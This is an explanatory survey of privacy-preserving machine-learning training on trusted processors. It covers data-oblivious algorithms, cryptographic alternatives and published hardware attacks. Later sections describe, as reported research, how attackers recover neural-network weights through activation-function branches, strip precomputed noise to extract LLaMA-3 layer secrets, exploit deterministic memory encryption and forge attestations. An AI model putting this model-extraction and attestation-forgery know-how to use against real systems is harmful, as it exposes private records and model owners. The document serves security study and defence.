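In the update phase, the program scans the data and computes the new profiles. Everything it needs for the current rating is already available, so it doesn't have to look up any profile by its number.

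The new profiles are then scattered among many older copies, at positions that depend on how many ratings each user has. In the extraction phase, the program collects exactly one new profile per user. It can't write out each new profile when it reaches it, because the timing of the writes within the scan would reveal how many ratings each user gave.

The copying phase does the reverse, making a copy of each profile for every rating that involves it, ready for the next scan. A user with 200 ratings needs 200 copies, for example. The program has to make these copies without revealing how many each profile needs.

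Both phases are difficult because the users are so unequal. Ohrimenko and colleagues deal with this by spreading the copies in an order they call an equally-interleaved expansion. Each element has a weight, the number of times it must appear. If there are n elements with total weight W, the program reads the sequence in chunks of W/n entries, and the order must let it take one new element from each chunk.

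Their example has three elements, a with weight 4 and b and c with weight 1 each. The total weight is 6, so the chunks have two entries. A suitable order is a, a, b, a, c, a:

| Chunk | Entries | New element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a | a |
| 2 | b, a | b |
| 3 | c, a | c |

To extract the elements, the program reads two entries and writes one, three times. An observer can't tell from this pattern that *a* appears four times. To make the copies, the program fetches one new element and writes two entries. It keeps *a* inside the processor for the second and third chunks.

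If the elements were ordered a, a, a, a, b, c, a program that wrote out the new elements after each chunk would reveal that a is the heavy one. It would write one element after the first chunk, none after the second and two, b and c, after the third.

A suitable order always exists if W/n is a whole number. It can be built by putting all copies of an element whose weight is at most the average into one chunk, then filling the rest of the chunk with copies of an element whose weight is at least the average. This leaves one fewer element and one fewer chunk, with the same average weight, so the step can be repeated until nothing is left. In the example, b goes into a chunk with one a, c goes into another with one a, and the last two copies of a fill the third. Chunk length depends only on the total number of ratings and the number of users, which are both public.

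The copies still have to reach the right places. A user's new profile has to end up beside each film the user rated, and the films are in a different order. Moving the copies there directly would reveal exactly who rated what, so the program needs oblivious sorting to hide the moves.

The finished model can also reveal ratings, even if the training leaked nothing. Anyone who has both the user profiles and the film profiles can multiply them to estimate every rating, so Nikolaenko and colleagues release only the film profiles. A user can combine these with their own ratings to work out their own profile at home, and then predict the rest. This is still unsafe if the other participants are fake. They describe how an operator could supply one victim's real ratings and dummy ratings for everyone else, then see from the finished film profiles which films the victim rated.

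### What the protection cost

Ohrimenko and colleagues timed each algorithm on a machine with a Skylake processor and compared it with unprotected code, whose running time is set to 1 in the table below. The second column gives the running time with the enclave and data encryption, and the third gives it when the algorithm is also oblivious. The last column divides the third by the second to show the slowdown from obliviousness alone.

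| Algorithm | Enclave and encryption | Also oblivious | Price of obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.91 | 2.99 | 1.57 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Matrix factorization | 1.07 | 115 | 107 |
| Decision trees | 1.22 | 31.1 | 25.5 |

Running inside the enclave adds little time except for k-means. A plausible reason is that k-means does little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so decrypting and loading the data takes up a larger share of its running time. A neural network does so much arithmetic on each record that this share is almost negligible.

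Obliviousness adds little overhead where the ordinary program already accesses nearly all its data. A neural network reads all its weights for every record, and a support vector machine reads all its weights and attributes, so only a few steps need dummy work. K-means already visits every centroid to measure distances, and the oblivious version visits each one a second time. Its overhead factor of 1.57 is consistent with the estimate that the arithmetic at most doubles.

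Protecting decision trees and matrix factorization adds a large overhead for the opposite reason. An ordinary program reads only the one node or the two profiles it needs, whereas an oblivious program scans each layer of the tree or, for matrix factorization, uses sorting. Batcher's sorting network has 153 rounds for 2¹⁷ entries, the nearest power of two above 100,000, and most entries take part in a comparison in each round. A single sort therefore handles each rating up to 153 times, while ordinary code handles it once per iteration. This rough count doesn't explain the measured factor of 107 in detail, but it is about the right size.

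The ratio of 31.1 for decision trees doesn't match the times Ohrimenko and colleagues give in the text. They report 255 milliseconds for the oblivious version against 10 milliseconds, a ratio of 25.5. Rounding can't explain the difference, since a ratio of 31.1 would need about 8.2 milliseconds. Dividing the two tree entries in their table also gives 25.5, so the 10 milliseconds may be the time inside the enclave without obliviousness, not the time of the unprotected code. Either way, the benchmark is too small to show much about large collections of trees that no longer fit in the processor's caches.

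The ratings dataset, the 100,000-rating version of MovieLens, is also small, with 943 users and 1,682 films. The ratings take up 1.2 megabytes at 12 bytes each, and storing a copy of a ten-number profile beside each one would add only a few megabytes. This fits easily into the 96 megabytes of protected memory on a Skylake processor, so the factor of 115 doesn't include the time needed to move data in and out of the enclave when memory runs short.

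The wasteful method of scanning every user-film pair also compares much better at this size than it does in general. MovieLens has about 1.59 million such pairs, only 16 times the number of ratings. Counting arithmetic alone, the scan would have a lower overhead than the measured factor of 115, and it needs no sorting. Sorting is the better approach on larger, sparser datasets, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ratings.

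### Against garbled circuits

The alternative in 2016 was cryptography, where the overhead was far higher than a factor of 115. Nikolaenko and colleagues used garbled circuits, a form of MPC that Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. It needs two operators who do not collude. One writes the whole computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and picks two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. In the basic scheme, this operator prepares four ciphertexts for each two-input gate, one per combination of inputs, each containing the key for the correct output. The other operator receives one key for each input wire, which is enough to open one ciphertext at each gate, and so works through the circuit without learning which bits the keys stand for.

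The circuit has to be complete before the data arrives, so its structure can't depend on the data. The 2013 design therefore needed sorting networks, and its algorithm was a useful starting point for enclaves, which also need a data-oblivious program. An enclave runs that program with ordinary processor instructions. In the 2013 system, XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, take almost no work, but each AND gate needs cryptographic work, and multiplying two 36-bit numbers takes many AND gates.

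*GraphSC* (Nayak, Wang and colleagues, 2015) is a faster system that spreads the garbled circuit over many processors. The times for one iteration compare as follows.

| System | Data | One iteration | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaenko and colleagues, 2013 | 14,683 ratings | 2.9 hours | 0.71 s |
| Nayak and colleagues, 2015 | 32,000 users, films and ratings | 2,048 s | 0.064 s |
| Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2016 | 100,000 ratings | 8 s | 0.00008 s |

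Per entry, the enclave was about 9,000 times faster than the 2013 cryptographic system and 800 times faster than the 2015 one, even though both ran on more hardware. The 2013 test used two servers with 16 cores each, and the 2015 test used 32 processors. Nayak and colleagues processed a million ratings with 128 processors on seven machines, but each iteration took 13 hours. They expected training a model to take about 20 iterations, or 11 days.

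This comparison is a bit unfair because the times come from different machines and the software differed too. Nayak and colleagues wrote their system in Java and did not use modern processors' encryption instructions. They expected those instructions to make it about 20 times faster, given a fast enough network. If they were right, the gap would shrink from 800-fold to 40-fold.

Each system can also be compared with unprotected code on the same hardware. Nayak and colleagues found their version 200,000 to 500,000 times slower than GraphLab, a highly optimised program for the same task, with equal numbers of processors. The enclave's slowdown factor of 115 is much smaller, but its baseline was different code and may have been less optimised.

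The 2013 circuit spent more than two thirds of its time computing the gradients and the rest sorting, because multiplication is so slow in a garbled circuit. In an enclave, multiplication takes almost no time, and most of the running time goes to moving data around in a regular pattern. Hiding the access pattern therefore increases running time by a much larger factor in the enclave than in the circuit, even though the enclave is much faster overall.

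The 2016 comparison leaves out a contemporary result. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2016) computes directly on encrypted data. It reports 1.5 minutes per iteration on a six-core personal computer and gives about 170 minutes for the 2013 system. If both times refer to the same 14,683 ratings, the newer method takes about 6 milliseconds per rating, and the enclave's lead drops to a factor of about 77, which is still large but short of several orders of magnitude.

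*Nudge* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2026) reports a cryptographic training method that uses four orders of magnitude less computation and communication than the earlier garbled-circuit systems. It splits the data among three servers so that no single server can read it. The servers work on the full table of users and items, including the empty cells, so they don't need the sorting. The method also replaces gradient descent with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the table by a vector. The three servers can do this on split data without exchanging messages. On the Netflix data, with half a million users and ten thousand items, training a whole model took 50 minutes on three 192-core machines.

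Henzinger and colleagues avoid trusted hardware partly because of its side channels. Their users must instead trust that the three operators follow the protocol and that no two of them combine their data. By default, each server also learns how many items each user rated, which the chunks in the 2016 design hide.

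## Oblivious training since 2017: larger models and newer processors

The 2016 design protected the use of a decision tree but not its training, did not cover steps such as max pooling, and put no limit on what the finished model reveals. Later systems filled these gaps one at a time. Protected memory also grew, from 96 megabytes on Skylake to 352 gigabytes in a recent system that runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor protects all of such a machine, including its operating system, instead of a single program.

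### Training decision trees

XGBoost is a popular library for boosted decision trees, which are trained one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones still make. *Secure collaborative training and inference for XGBoost* (Law, Leung and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that runs obliviously on a cluster of enclaves. Each party encrypts each of its rows separately so that the enclaves can divide them up. It also binds each row to its row number and the total number of rows, so the cloud can't drop or duplicate a row unnoticed. The enclaves carry out a command only if every party has signed it.

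To add a node to a tree, the program needs the attribute and threshold that best split the records. It divides each attribute into bins, such as ten-year age groups, and adds up the gradients of the records in each bin. These totals are enough to compare possible thresholds. An ordinary program updates only the bin that a record falls into, so the memory address it accesses reveals the patient's age group. Law and colleagues note that the trace of ordinary training also reveals which attribute each node tests and the complete ordering of the records.

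The oblivious version sets the bin boundaries with a sorting network and scans the bins whenever it updates one. After a split, it updates a marker on every record to show which node the record now belongs to, instead of moving records into separate lists. The shape of the tree could also leak information, because ordinary training adds nodes one by one where they are needed to fit the data. The oblivious version always builds a full tree, level by level, so a tree with six levels of questions has 63 nodes even if ten would have been enough.

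An observer still learns sizes, such as the number of records. Law and colleagues also exclude attacks based on timing, power consumption and transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions speculatively and then discards them. They argue that manufacturers usually patch transient-execution flaws promptly.

### Deep networks and the finished model

*Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) describes Myelin, a system that trains image networks in a single enclave. Myelin replaces max pooling with an oblivious version and requests a fixed-size chunk from every party at each step, so network traffic does not depend on the data. It also closes a timing channel that the 2016 design left open. Processors take extra cycles to handle subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, so how long a multiplication takes can reveal that one of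 its inputs was tiny. Myelin adds a small number to the data to keep it out of this range.

Its main addition is differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ R] + δ.

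If ε is small, someone who studies the model can hardly tell whether a particular patient was in the data. Myelin limits the length of each record's gradient, so that no record has a large effect, and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. Hynes and colleagues set ε to 4 and δ to 0.00001. Since e⁴ is about 55, including one patient's record could make some models up to 55 times as likely, which is a weak formal guarantee.

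They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images.

| Network | Minutes per pass, unprotected | Minutes per pass, Myelin | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, Myelin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG9 | 6.12 | 6.68 | 89.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-32 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 92.4% | 90.8% |

Privacy thus reduced accuracy noticeably but added only 5% to 9% to the running time. These timings are imprecise, since ResNet-32 without differential privacy ran faster in Myelin, at 11.4 minutes per pass, than in the unprotected baseline. The test machine's Xeon E5-2690 v4 also predates the Skylake generation, so the enclave may have been simulated in software, without the overhead of memory encryption. The low overhead is still plausible, because dense matrix multiplication already accesses memory in a regular pattern.

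Myelin is also easier to review than a conventional library. Its runtime has about 1,500 lines of code, while Hynes and colleagues estimate that running a standard numerical library in an enclave would require the parties to trust more than 100,000 lines.

### Recovering weights through an activation function

In 2016 Ohrimenko and colleagues warned that activation functions can leak information, because programs often compute them by branching between several formulas. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used this leak to recover a network's weights. They attacked a trained network that predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. It ran in an SGX enclave on TensorFlow Microlite, a small version of the TensorFlow library.

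The first layer has 100 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the activation function, here the exponential function. The layer has 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The attacker controls the operating system, knows the program and the network's structure, and can choose the inputs, but can't read these 1,200 numbers.

The exponential function in Intel's enclave library follows one of eleven code paths, depending on its input. Above about 88.72, the result is too large for the number format, so the function stops after 17 instructions, fewer than it needs for a normal result. The attacker counts the instructions with SGX-Step, a tool that interrupts the enclave after every instruction and records which pages it accessed.

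Suppose a neuron has one input and no bias, and the short route first appears when the input reaches 3.2164. The weight times 3.2164 must then equal 88.72168, so the weight is about 27.58. The attacker finds this point by binary search, halving the remaining range with each query. A real neuron in this network has 11 weights and a bias, so the attacker finds 12 such points and solves 12 linear equations.

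With 20 steps per search, the average error was below 1%. For the whole layer, this takes 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 queries, plus some for calibration. With 55 steps, the average error fell to about 0.04%, although the worst estimate was still about 15% off. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which uses only a model's answers, needs around 100 queries per parameter instead of 20 and also requires the output probabilities.

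Spielman and colleagues also recovered the first layer of a small network that uses the sigmoid, another common activation function. They could only partly recover its second layer. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't feed the next layer numbers large enough to reach its thresholds.

They then looked for similar leaks in widely used libraries. PyTorch's sigmoid calls a standard exponential function that branches on its input. Its softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, is safe if the processor supports certain vector instructions. But an SGX enclave relies on the untrusted operating system to report whether it does, so an attacker can falsely report that it doesn't and force the program to use the leaky version. In TensorFlow Microlite, the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, had no branch at the compiler's default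 setting but gained one when they switched optimisation off.

They recommend the 2016 repair, which replaces branches with conditional moves or similar operations. Limiting input size or the number of queries would slow an attacker down, but they regard this only as a supplement.

The attack would not work unchanged against training, because a binary search needs the weights to stay the same and training changes them after every batch. But the branches would still reveal to an observer which range a neuron's input fell into for each private record. Spielman and colleagues leave attacks on training to future research.

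### Accesses inside the protected region

According to Qu and colleagues, early oblivious systems for trusted processors mainly hid how an enclave accesses encrypted data stored outside it. Path ORAM, for example, hides which patient record a program fetches from ordinary memory, but unprotected lookups in the position map or the private store inside the enclave would still reveal which record was fetched.

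Oblix, a search index from 2018, introduced the term double obliviousness for designs that hide memory accesses both inside and outside the enclave. The 2016 learning algorithms already met this standard in substance, since Ohrimenko and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees every cache line the enclave touches. Double obliviousness matters even more in a confidential virtual machine, where nearly all the working data is in protected memory.

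### Sparse training of very wide layers

TENNOR, a system by Qu and colleagues, applies double obliviousness to networks that choose among a very large number of labels. Such a network might tag encyclopedia articles by choosing from hundreds of thousands of categories, with one output neuron for each category. Computing every output neuron for every article takes a lot of arithmetic. Sparse training avoids most of this work by selecting a small set of neurons for each record and updating only those.

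But the selection depends on the record. Training on an article about football selects neurons for football categories, so their addresses reveal the topic even though the text is encrypted. The same problem arises in federated learning when parties send only some entries of their updates. Qu and colleagues cite OLIVE, a 2023 system that adds up such sparse updates obliviously.

**How hashing selects neurons.** TENNOR builds on SLIDE, an unprotected training program that selects neurons with a hash table. SLIDE uses winner-take-all hashing, which takes a fixed random selection of a vector's entries and records the position of the largest. If the selected entries are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the hash is 2. Several selections give a signature such as (2, 4, 1), which identifies a bucket in the table. Vectors whose entries have a similar ranking tend to get the same signature. SLIDE stores each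 neuron under the signature of its weights, hashes the layer's input, and retrieves the neurons in the matching bucket.

A single changed winner is enough to send the lookup to the wrong bucket. SLIDE therefore keeps many tables, 50 in this comparison, each with different random selections. TENNOR uses one table but looks in more of its buckets. It generates further signatures by replacing the winner with the second or third largest entry, in up to three positions. A signature of K positions then leads to

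1 + 2K + 4·K(K − 1)/2 + 8·K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6

buckets. This makes 27 for K = 3 and 131 for K = 5, the value for the largest dataset in the speed tests. In accuracy tests on four datasets, one table performed almost as well as 50, and in several cases the difference had nearly vanished after about ten passes over the data.

TENNOR hides its bucket lookups by going through all the buckets and checking which records need each one. Looking up 131 buckets for each record would reveal the buckets' addresses.

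1. The program computes the signatures for every record in a batch and writes a request for each. With 32 records and 131 signatures, there are 4,192 requests.
2. It arranges the requests in an oblivious hash table, using sorting networks.
3. It goes through every bucket of neurons in a fixed order. For each bucket it checks a fixed number of places in the request table and uses conditional moves to copy the neurons into the matching requests. Dummy neurons pad all buckets to the same size.
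4. It sorts the requests back into the order of the records and trains the copied neurons.
5. It merges the changes where several requests hold copies of the same neuron, and writes the results back in another full pass.

The oblivious hash table is secure only if the program looks up each signature at most once, and going through the buckets once guarantees this. Qu and colleagues prove by simulation that the trace depends only on public parameters, such as the batch size and the number of buckets. Their proof assumes that the sorting and hashing operations are secure.

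The speed-ups compare TENNOR with SLIDE running on top of Path ORAM. Both systems ran in a Google Cloud virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, and the table shows TENNOR's times with 44 threads.

| Dataset | Output neurons | Path ORAM, one batch | TENNOR, one batch | Speed-up | TENNOR, one pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 248 seconds | 37 | 30.5 hours |
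| Amazon-Sub | 92,814 | 16 hours | 696 seconds | 83 | 257 hours |
| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 1,578 seconds | 470 | 24,364 hours |

The lowest speed-up, about 13-fold, comes from the smallest dataset with eight threads. The reduction from 208 hours to 26 minutes is for only one batch of 32 records. Qu and colleagues extrapolate the times for a full pass over the data, and their estimate for Wiki-325K is almost three years.

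The Path ORAM program uses only one thread, so part of TENNOR's speed-up over it comes from parallel work. It also uses 50 tables, while TENNOR uses one. However, the Path ORAM program protects less, because it hides accesses to stored neurons but not the computation on them. A doubly oblivious version would be even slower.

A more important missing comparison is with a program that computes every output neuron for every record. Such a program has a regular trace and needs no hashing or sorting. On Wiki-325K, the output layer connects 128 values to 325,056 neurons, so a forward pass on 32 records takes about 1.3 billion multiplications. Qu and colleagues measured similar work for a front end that processes every input, including the zeros. That takes about 6.6 billion multiplications on this dataset, and they found that it would add at most 0.07%, or about 1.1 seconds, to the time per batch.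 At that speed, the output layer's forward pass would take around 0.2 seconds, and the forward and backward passes together less than a second. This rough estimate leaves out some steps, but it is so far below 1,578 seconds that sparse training may well lose its advantage once a program has to hide the sparsity pattern.

By default, TENNOR keeps the values of the non-zero inputs private but leaves their positions public. If each input stands for a word, an observer learns which words an article contains. In a hospital's data, the positions could show which diagnoses a patient has, which may be most of the information in the record. The front end would hide the positions with little overhead, but the published timings don't include that overhead.

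Timing attacks are out of scope, as in 2016. Qu and colleagues also don't claim that the whole compiled program is oblivious. They wrote the basic operations in assembly language and turned off compiler optimisation to keep the compiler from adding branches to the rest. But turning off optimisation can also introduce branches, as it did in the ReLU example.

### Memory that an attacker cannot watch

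Oblivious programs are slow largely because they are designed for an attacker who can watch every memory access. If a processor had some oblivious memory, where accesses are invisible to the attacker, a program could process whatever data fit there normally. In *How Would Oblivious Memory Boost Graph Analytics on Trusted Processors?*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how much time this would save, assuming oblivious memory the size of a core's L2 cache (1.25 megabytes on their machine).

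Their application was graph analysis, not model training. For example, several banks might combine their transaction records to find fraud that none could detect alone. Accounts are the points of the graph, and transactions are the links between them. For each link from u to v, a typical program reads a value at u and updates one at v, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal who paid whom.

The prototype, ObliGE, divides the points into chunks small enough that two fit in oblivious memory. It loads the chunks one pair at a time, in a fixed order, and processes all the links between them with ordinary reads and writes. Dummy links pad every pair's list to the same length. In the main test, only 36% of the entries were real links.

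That test used a graph of 11.2 million websites and 387 million links. Ten iterations of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, took 3.3 seconds in ObliGE. A program based on oblivious sorting needed 612 seconds with the same oblivious memory and 1,829 seconds without it. An unprotected program took 1.0 second, and it had a larger lead on two other tasks, where it could skip parts of the graph that ObliGE must always scan.

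These figures describe hardware that doesn't exist yet. Yu and colleagues ran ObliGE on an ordinary processor and assumed that nobody could observe a chosen region of memory. They propose two ways to build such a region. One would let enclaves use the cache directly as memory, as firmware already does before a computer's main memory is ready. The other would let a program keep a range of addresses in the L2 cache. They argue that neither needs additional memory on the chip, but they haven't built or simulated the circuits.

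Matrix factorization could benefit in the same way, because a rating is a link between a user and a film. The MovieLens data has 2,625 users and films in total. If each profile holds ten 4-byte numbers, all the profiles together take about 105 kilobytes, which would easily fit into the assumed oblivious memory. The program could then update them in place, without the sorting that makes the 2016 version slow.

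### Graphics processors

These systems all compute on central processors, but large networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications in parallel. One workaround is to keep the secrets in an enclave and give an untrusted GPU only disguised arithmetic. Slalom, an early system of this type, did this for running networks that were already trained. The gain was sometimes small. On the image network MobileNet, Hynes and colleagues list 35.7 images per second for Slalom and 35.1 for Myelin without a GPU.

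A common way to disguise the data is to add random noise. To multiply a private vector a by a weight matrix W, the enclave adds a random vector m to a and sends a + m to the GPU. The GPU returns (a + m)W, and the enclave subtracts mW to get aW. But computing mW takes as much work as computing aW, so the enclave saves no work unless it has prepared mW in advance.

Some designs therefore prepare a few noise vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions for each query. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this is insecure. If the enclave mixes ten vectors, the noise can vary in only ten independent directions, while the data has many more. An attacker who collects enough queries can identify these directions with linear algebra and remove the noise. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer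 of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and found that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

Training makes this approach harder still. The weights change after every batch, so a product mW that the enclave has prepared soon becomes useless.

A GPU with its own protection would make such disguises unnecessary. Saini and colleagues list NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, Intel TDX and AMD SEV among the technologies beginning to remove the memory and speed limits of older enclaves. They add that limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators still hold back adoption. Protecting the GPU's memory would help joint training considerably, because dense networks could run closer to their usual speed. It would not by itself make a program data-oblivious, since a sparse selection of neurons, for example, would still depend on the data.

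### Obliviousness in practice

Law and colleagues report that several industry partners have adopted their version of XGBoost, and Qu and colleagues say that the messaging service Signal uses Path ORAM in enclaves. In both cases, the software rather than the processor provides the protection.

A hospital that joins a training service on such hardware therefore can't infer from a valid attestation that the trace is safe. The hospital, or someone it trusts, still has to check the compiled program for accesses that depend on the data.

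## Attacks on the trusted processors themselves, 2018 to 2026

Data-oblivious software protects private records only if nobody can read an enclave's contents inside the chip, the chip encrypts every write differently even when the data is the same, and only genuine hardware can sign an attestation. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers broke each of these assumptions on commercial processors. The manufacturers fixed some of the flaws, but the one that matters most to data-oblivious programs is a design decision that an update can't reverse.

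### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software alone could read the contents of SGX enclaves. The attack uses transient execution, in which instructions that a processor runs speculatively and then discards can still leave traces in the cache. A flaw in how Intel's chips handled transient execution let attackers recover enclave data from the processor's cache, where it is in plaintext.

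The attack worked whatever code the enclave ran. A data-oblivious training program would have leaked as much as an ordinary one, because the attacker could read the patient records directly, without the trace.

Van Bulck and colleagues also extracted the keys that Intel's own enclaves use for remote attestation, which they say affect millions of devices. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that a genuine processor is running the agreed program, even if no such processor is involved. A distant hospital sees only the signature, so it cannot tell the forged statement from a real one.

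Intel then investigated the attack and found related variants that threaten virtual machines. Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues explain in a later overview that one virtual machine could read memory belonging to another or to the hypervisor. Patches for these variants were already available when the researchers announced their findings, according to the American Technion Society's *Researchers Break Through Intel SGX* (2018). Attestation helps enforce such patches because it shows whether a machine has the current updates, so a hospital can refuse one that doesn't.

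This supports Law and colleagues' argument that manufacturers usually patch such flaws promptly. But a patch can't recover records that have already leaked, and new flaws kept appearing. *SGAxe*, by Van Schaik and colleagues, builds on CacheOut, a later attack that also retrieved the contents of enclave memory.

### When the same value gives the same ciphertext

The Skylake encryption unit gave every cache line a version number that changed at each write. These numbers take up space, and the tree that protects them grows with the memory it covers. Intel's server processors use neither the version numbers nor the tree. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim was to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

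The newer scheme, AES-XTS, derives a mask T from the address and encrypts a 16-byte block P as

C = AES(K; P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

Only P changes in this formula from one write to the next, so the same value at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. This is called deterministic encryption, and Intel TDX, Scalable SGX (the server version of SGX) and AMD SEV-SNP all use it.

Consider the program that counts diabetic patients. With omove, the operation that chooses between two values without branching, its conditional write is:

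```
count = omove(c, count + 1, count)
```

The condition c is 1 if the patient is diabetic and 0 otherwise. Suppose the count is 12 and its ciphertext begins with 8f. An observer with a probe on the memory would see something like this:

| Patient | Value written | Ciphertext with fresh encryption | Ciphertext with deterministic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (c = 0) | 12 | 8f becomes 3c | 8f stays 8f |
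| Diabetic (c = 1) | 13 | 8f becomes d1 | 8f becomes 5e |

With deterministic encryption, the observer learns the diagnosis, although the program runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses in every case.

This invalidates the 2016 proof, in which a simulator has to produce a convincing trace without seeing the records. Two files can have the same public parameters and differ only in this patient's diagnosis. The ciphertext must stay the same in one file's trace and change in the other's. The simulator receives the same input for both files, so it can't match both traces.

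The rewritten learning algorithms also rely on dummy writes. Oblivious k-means adds zero to the counts of all groups but one. If each count has its own 16-byte block, the block whose ciphertext changes identifies the patient's group. In a neural network, most weights change slightly at every step, so their ciphertexts seldom repeat. But the list that encodes a digit's label has only ten possible values. If the program reuses the same buffer for every image, an observer can sort the images by label without decrypting anything.

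An attacker who learns what a few ciphertexts stand for can then compile a dictionary for each address. *HyperTheft*, which a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates to 2024, used ciphertext side channels to extract a model's weights.

### Who can see the ciphertext, and what hiding it costs

On AMD processors, attackers initially didn't need a probe, because the hypervisor was allowed to read a virtual machine's encrypted memory. In *CIPHERLEAKS* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues exploited this by watching the memory page where the processor saves a virtual machine's registers whenever it pauses the machine. They inferred register values from changes in the ciphertext and broke RSA and ECDSA signature implementations written to resist side channels.

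A year later, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (Li, Wilke and colleagues) found that the leak could come from any page, including pages that hold programs' ordinary working data, so a fix that covers only saved registers is not enough. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues) describes the problem as a severe threat to every trusted processor with deterministic memory encryption, and offers a tool that finds vulnerable code in cryptographic libraries.

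AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 processors, according to its *SNPeek* bulletin. The feature stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, but the ciphertext still travels over the wires to the memory chips. Chuang and colleagues probed those wires on a Zen 5 machine and extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine.

Software can also add the randomness that the memory encryption lacks. *Cipherfix* (Wichelmann et al., 2022) points out that data-oblivious code does not close the ciphertext side channel, and proposes a way to harden existing programs. *CipherGuard* (2025) builds a countermeasure into the compiler.

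One simple approach is to make sure a stored block never repeats. A 16-byte block could hold a 4-byte number and a 12-byte counter that the program increases at every write, so the ciphertext changes even if the number doesn't. The program must write both with a single instruction, since an attacker who interrupts it between two writes could observe each change separately.

With this protection, a cache line that held sixteen numbers holds four, so a hidden update to a table of 1,024 numbers touches 256 lines instead of 64. The program also can't add counters to the registers that the processor saves on its own, so the manufacturer has to protect those.

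### Cheap access to the memory wires

For a long time, the cost of equipment seemed to limit attacks on the wires between processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000, but they built their own setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Its main component is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

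Researchers have disclosed four such attacks since autumn 2025. The module for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it. SecurityWeek puts the equipment for WireTap at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting a machine's attestation key took 45 minutes. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended this work to newer memory. The most recent attack is *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of computer memory.

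| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Memory | Technologies broken | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX key extracted, SEV-SNP reports forged |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Scalable SGX | SGX key extracted |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX and TDX reports forged |
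| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | TDX reports forged |

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that recover keys by recognising repeated ciphertexts, so they depend on the encryption being deterministic. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap applies to third-generation Xeon processors, and TEE.fail extends it to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

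Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system's kernel. This requirement gives little protection in joint training, because the server's operator has that control from the start.

Chuang and colleagues attacked a machine that had every current update and Intel's fully trusted status, so a hospital that checked for patches would have accepted it. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, while running the workload without any protection. A protected GPU therefore doesn't solve the problem if the attestation that ties it to the rest of the machine is forged.

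Battering RAM and DDRop alter what the processor reads. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses. DDRop discards selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data, which still decrypts correctly. The tree of counters on Skylake would have detected the stale data and halted the machine, but the newer processors have no such check.

DDRop did the most damage on Intel TDX. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues read the memory of another customer's virtual machine without leaving a trace in its attestation. Intel's stronger integrity mode prevents this, but even in that mode they could run any program in their own virtual machine and obtain a valid attestation for a different, trusted program. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

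### Attacks without physical access

Several recent attacks on AMD processors needed no circuit board. StackWarp let a malicious host run code inside a confidential virtual machine by exploiting hyperthreading, where two programs share a processor core (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025.

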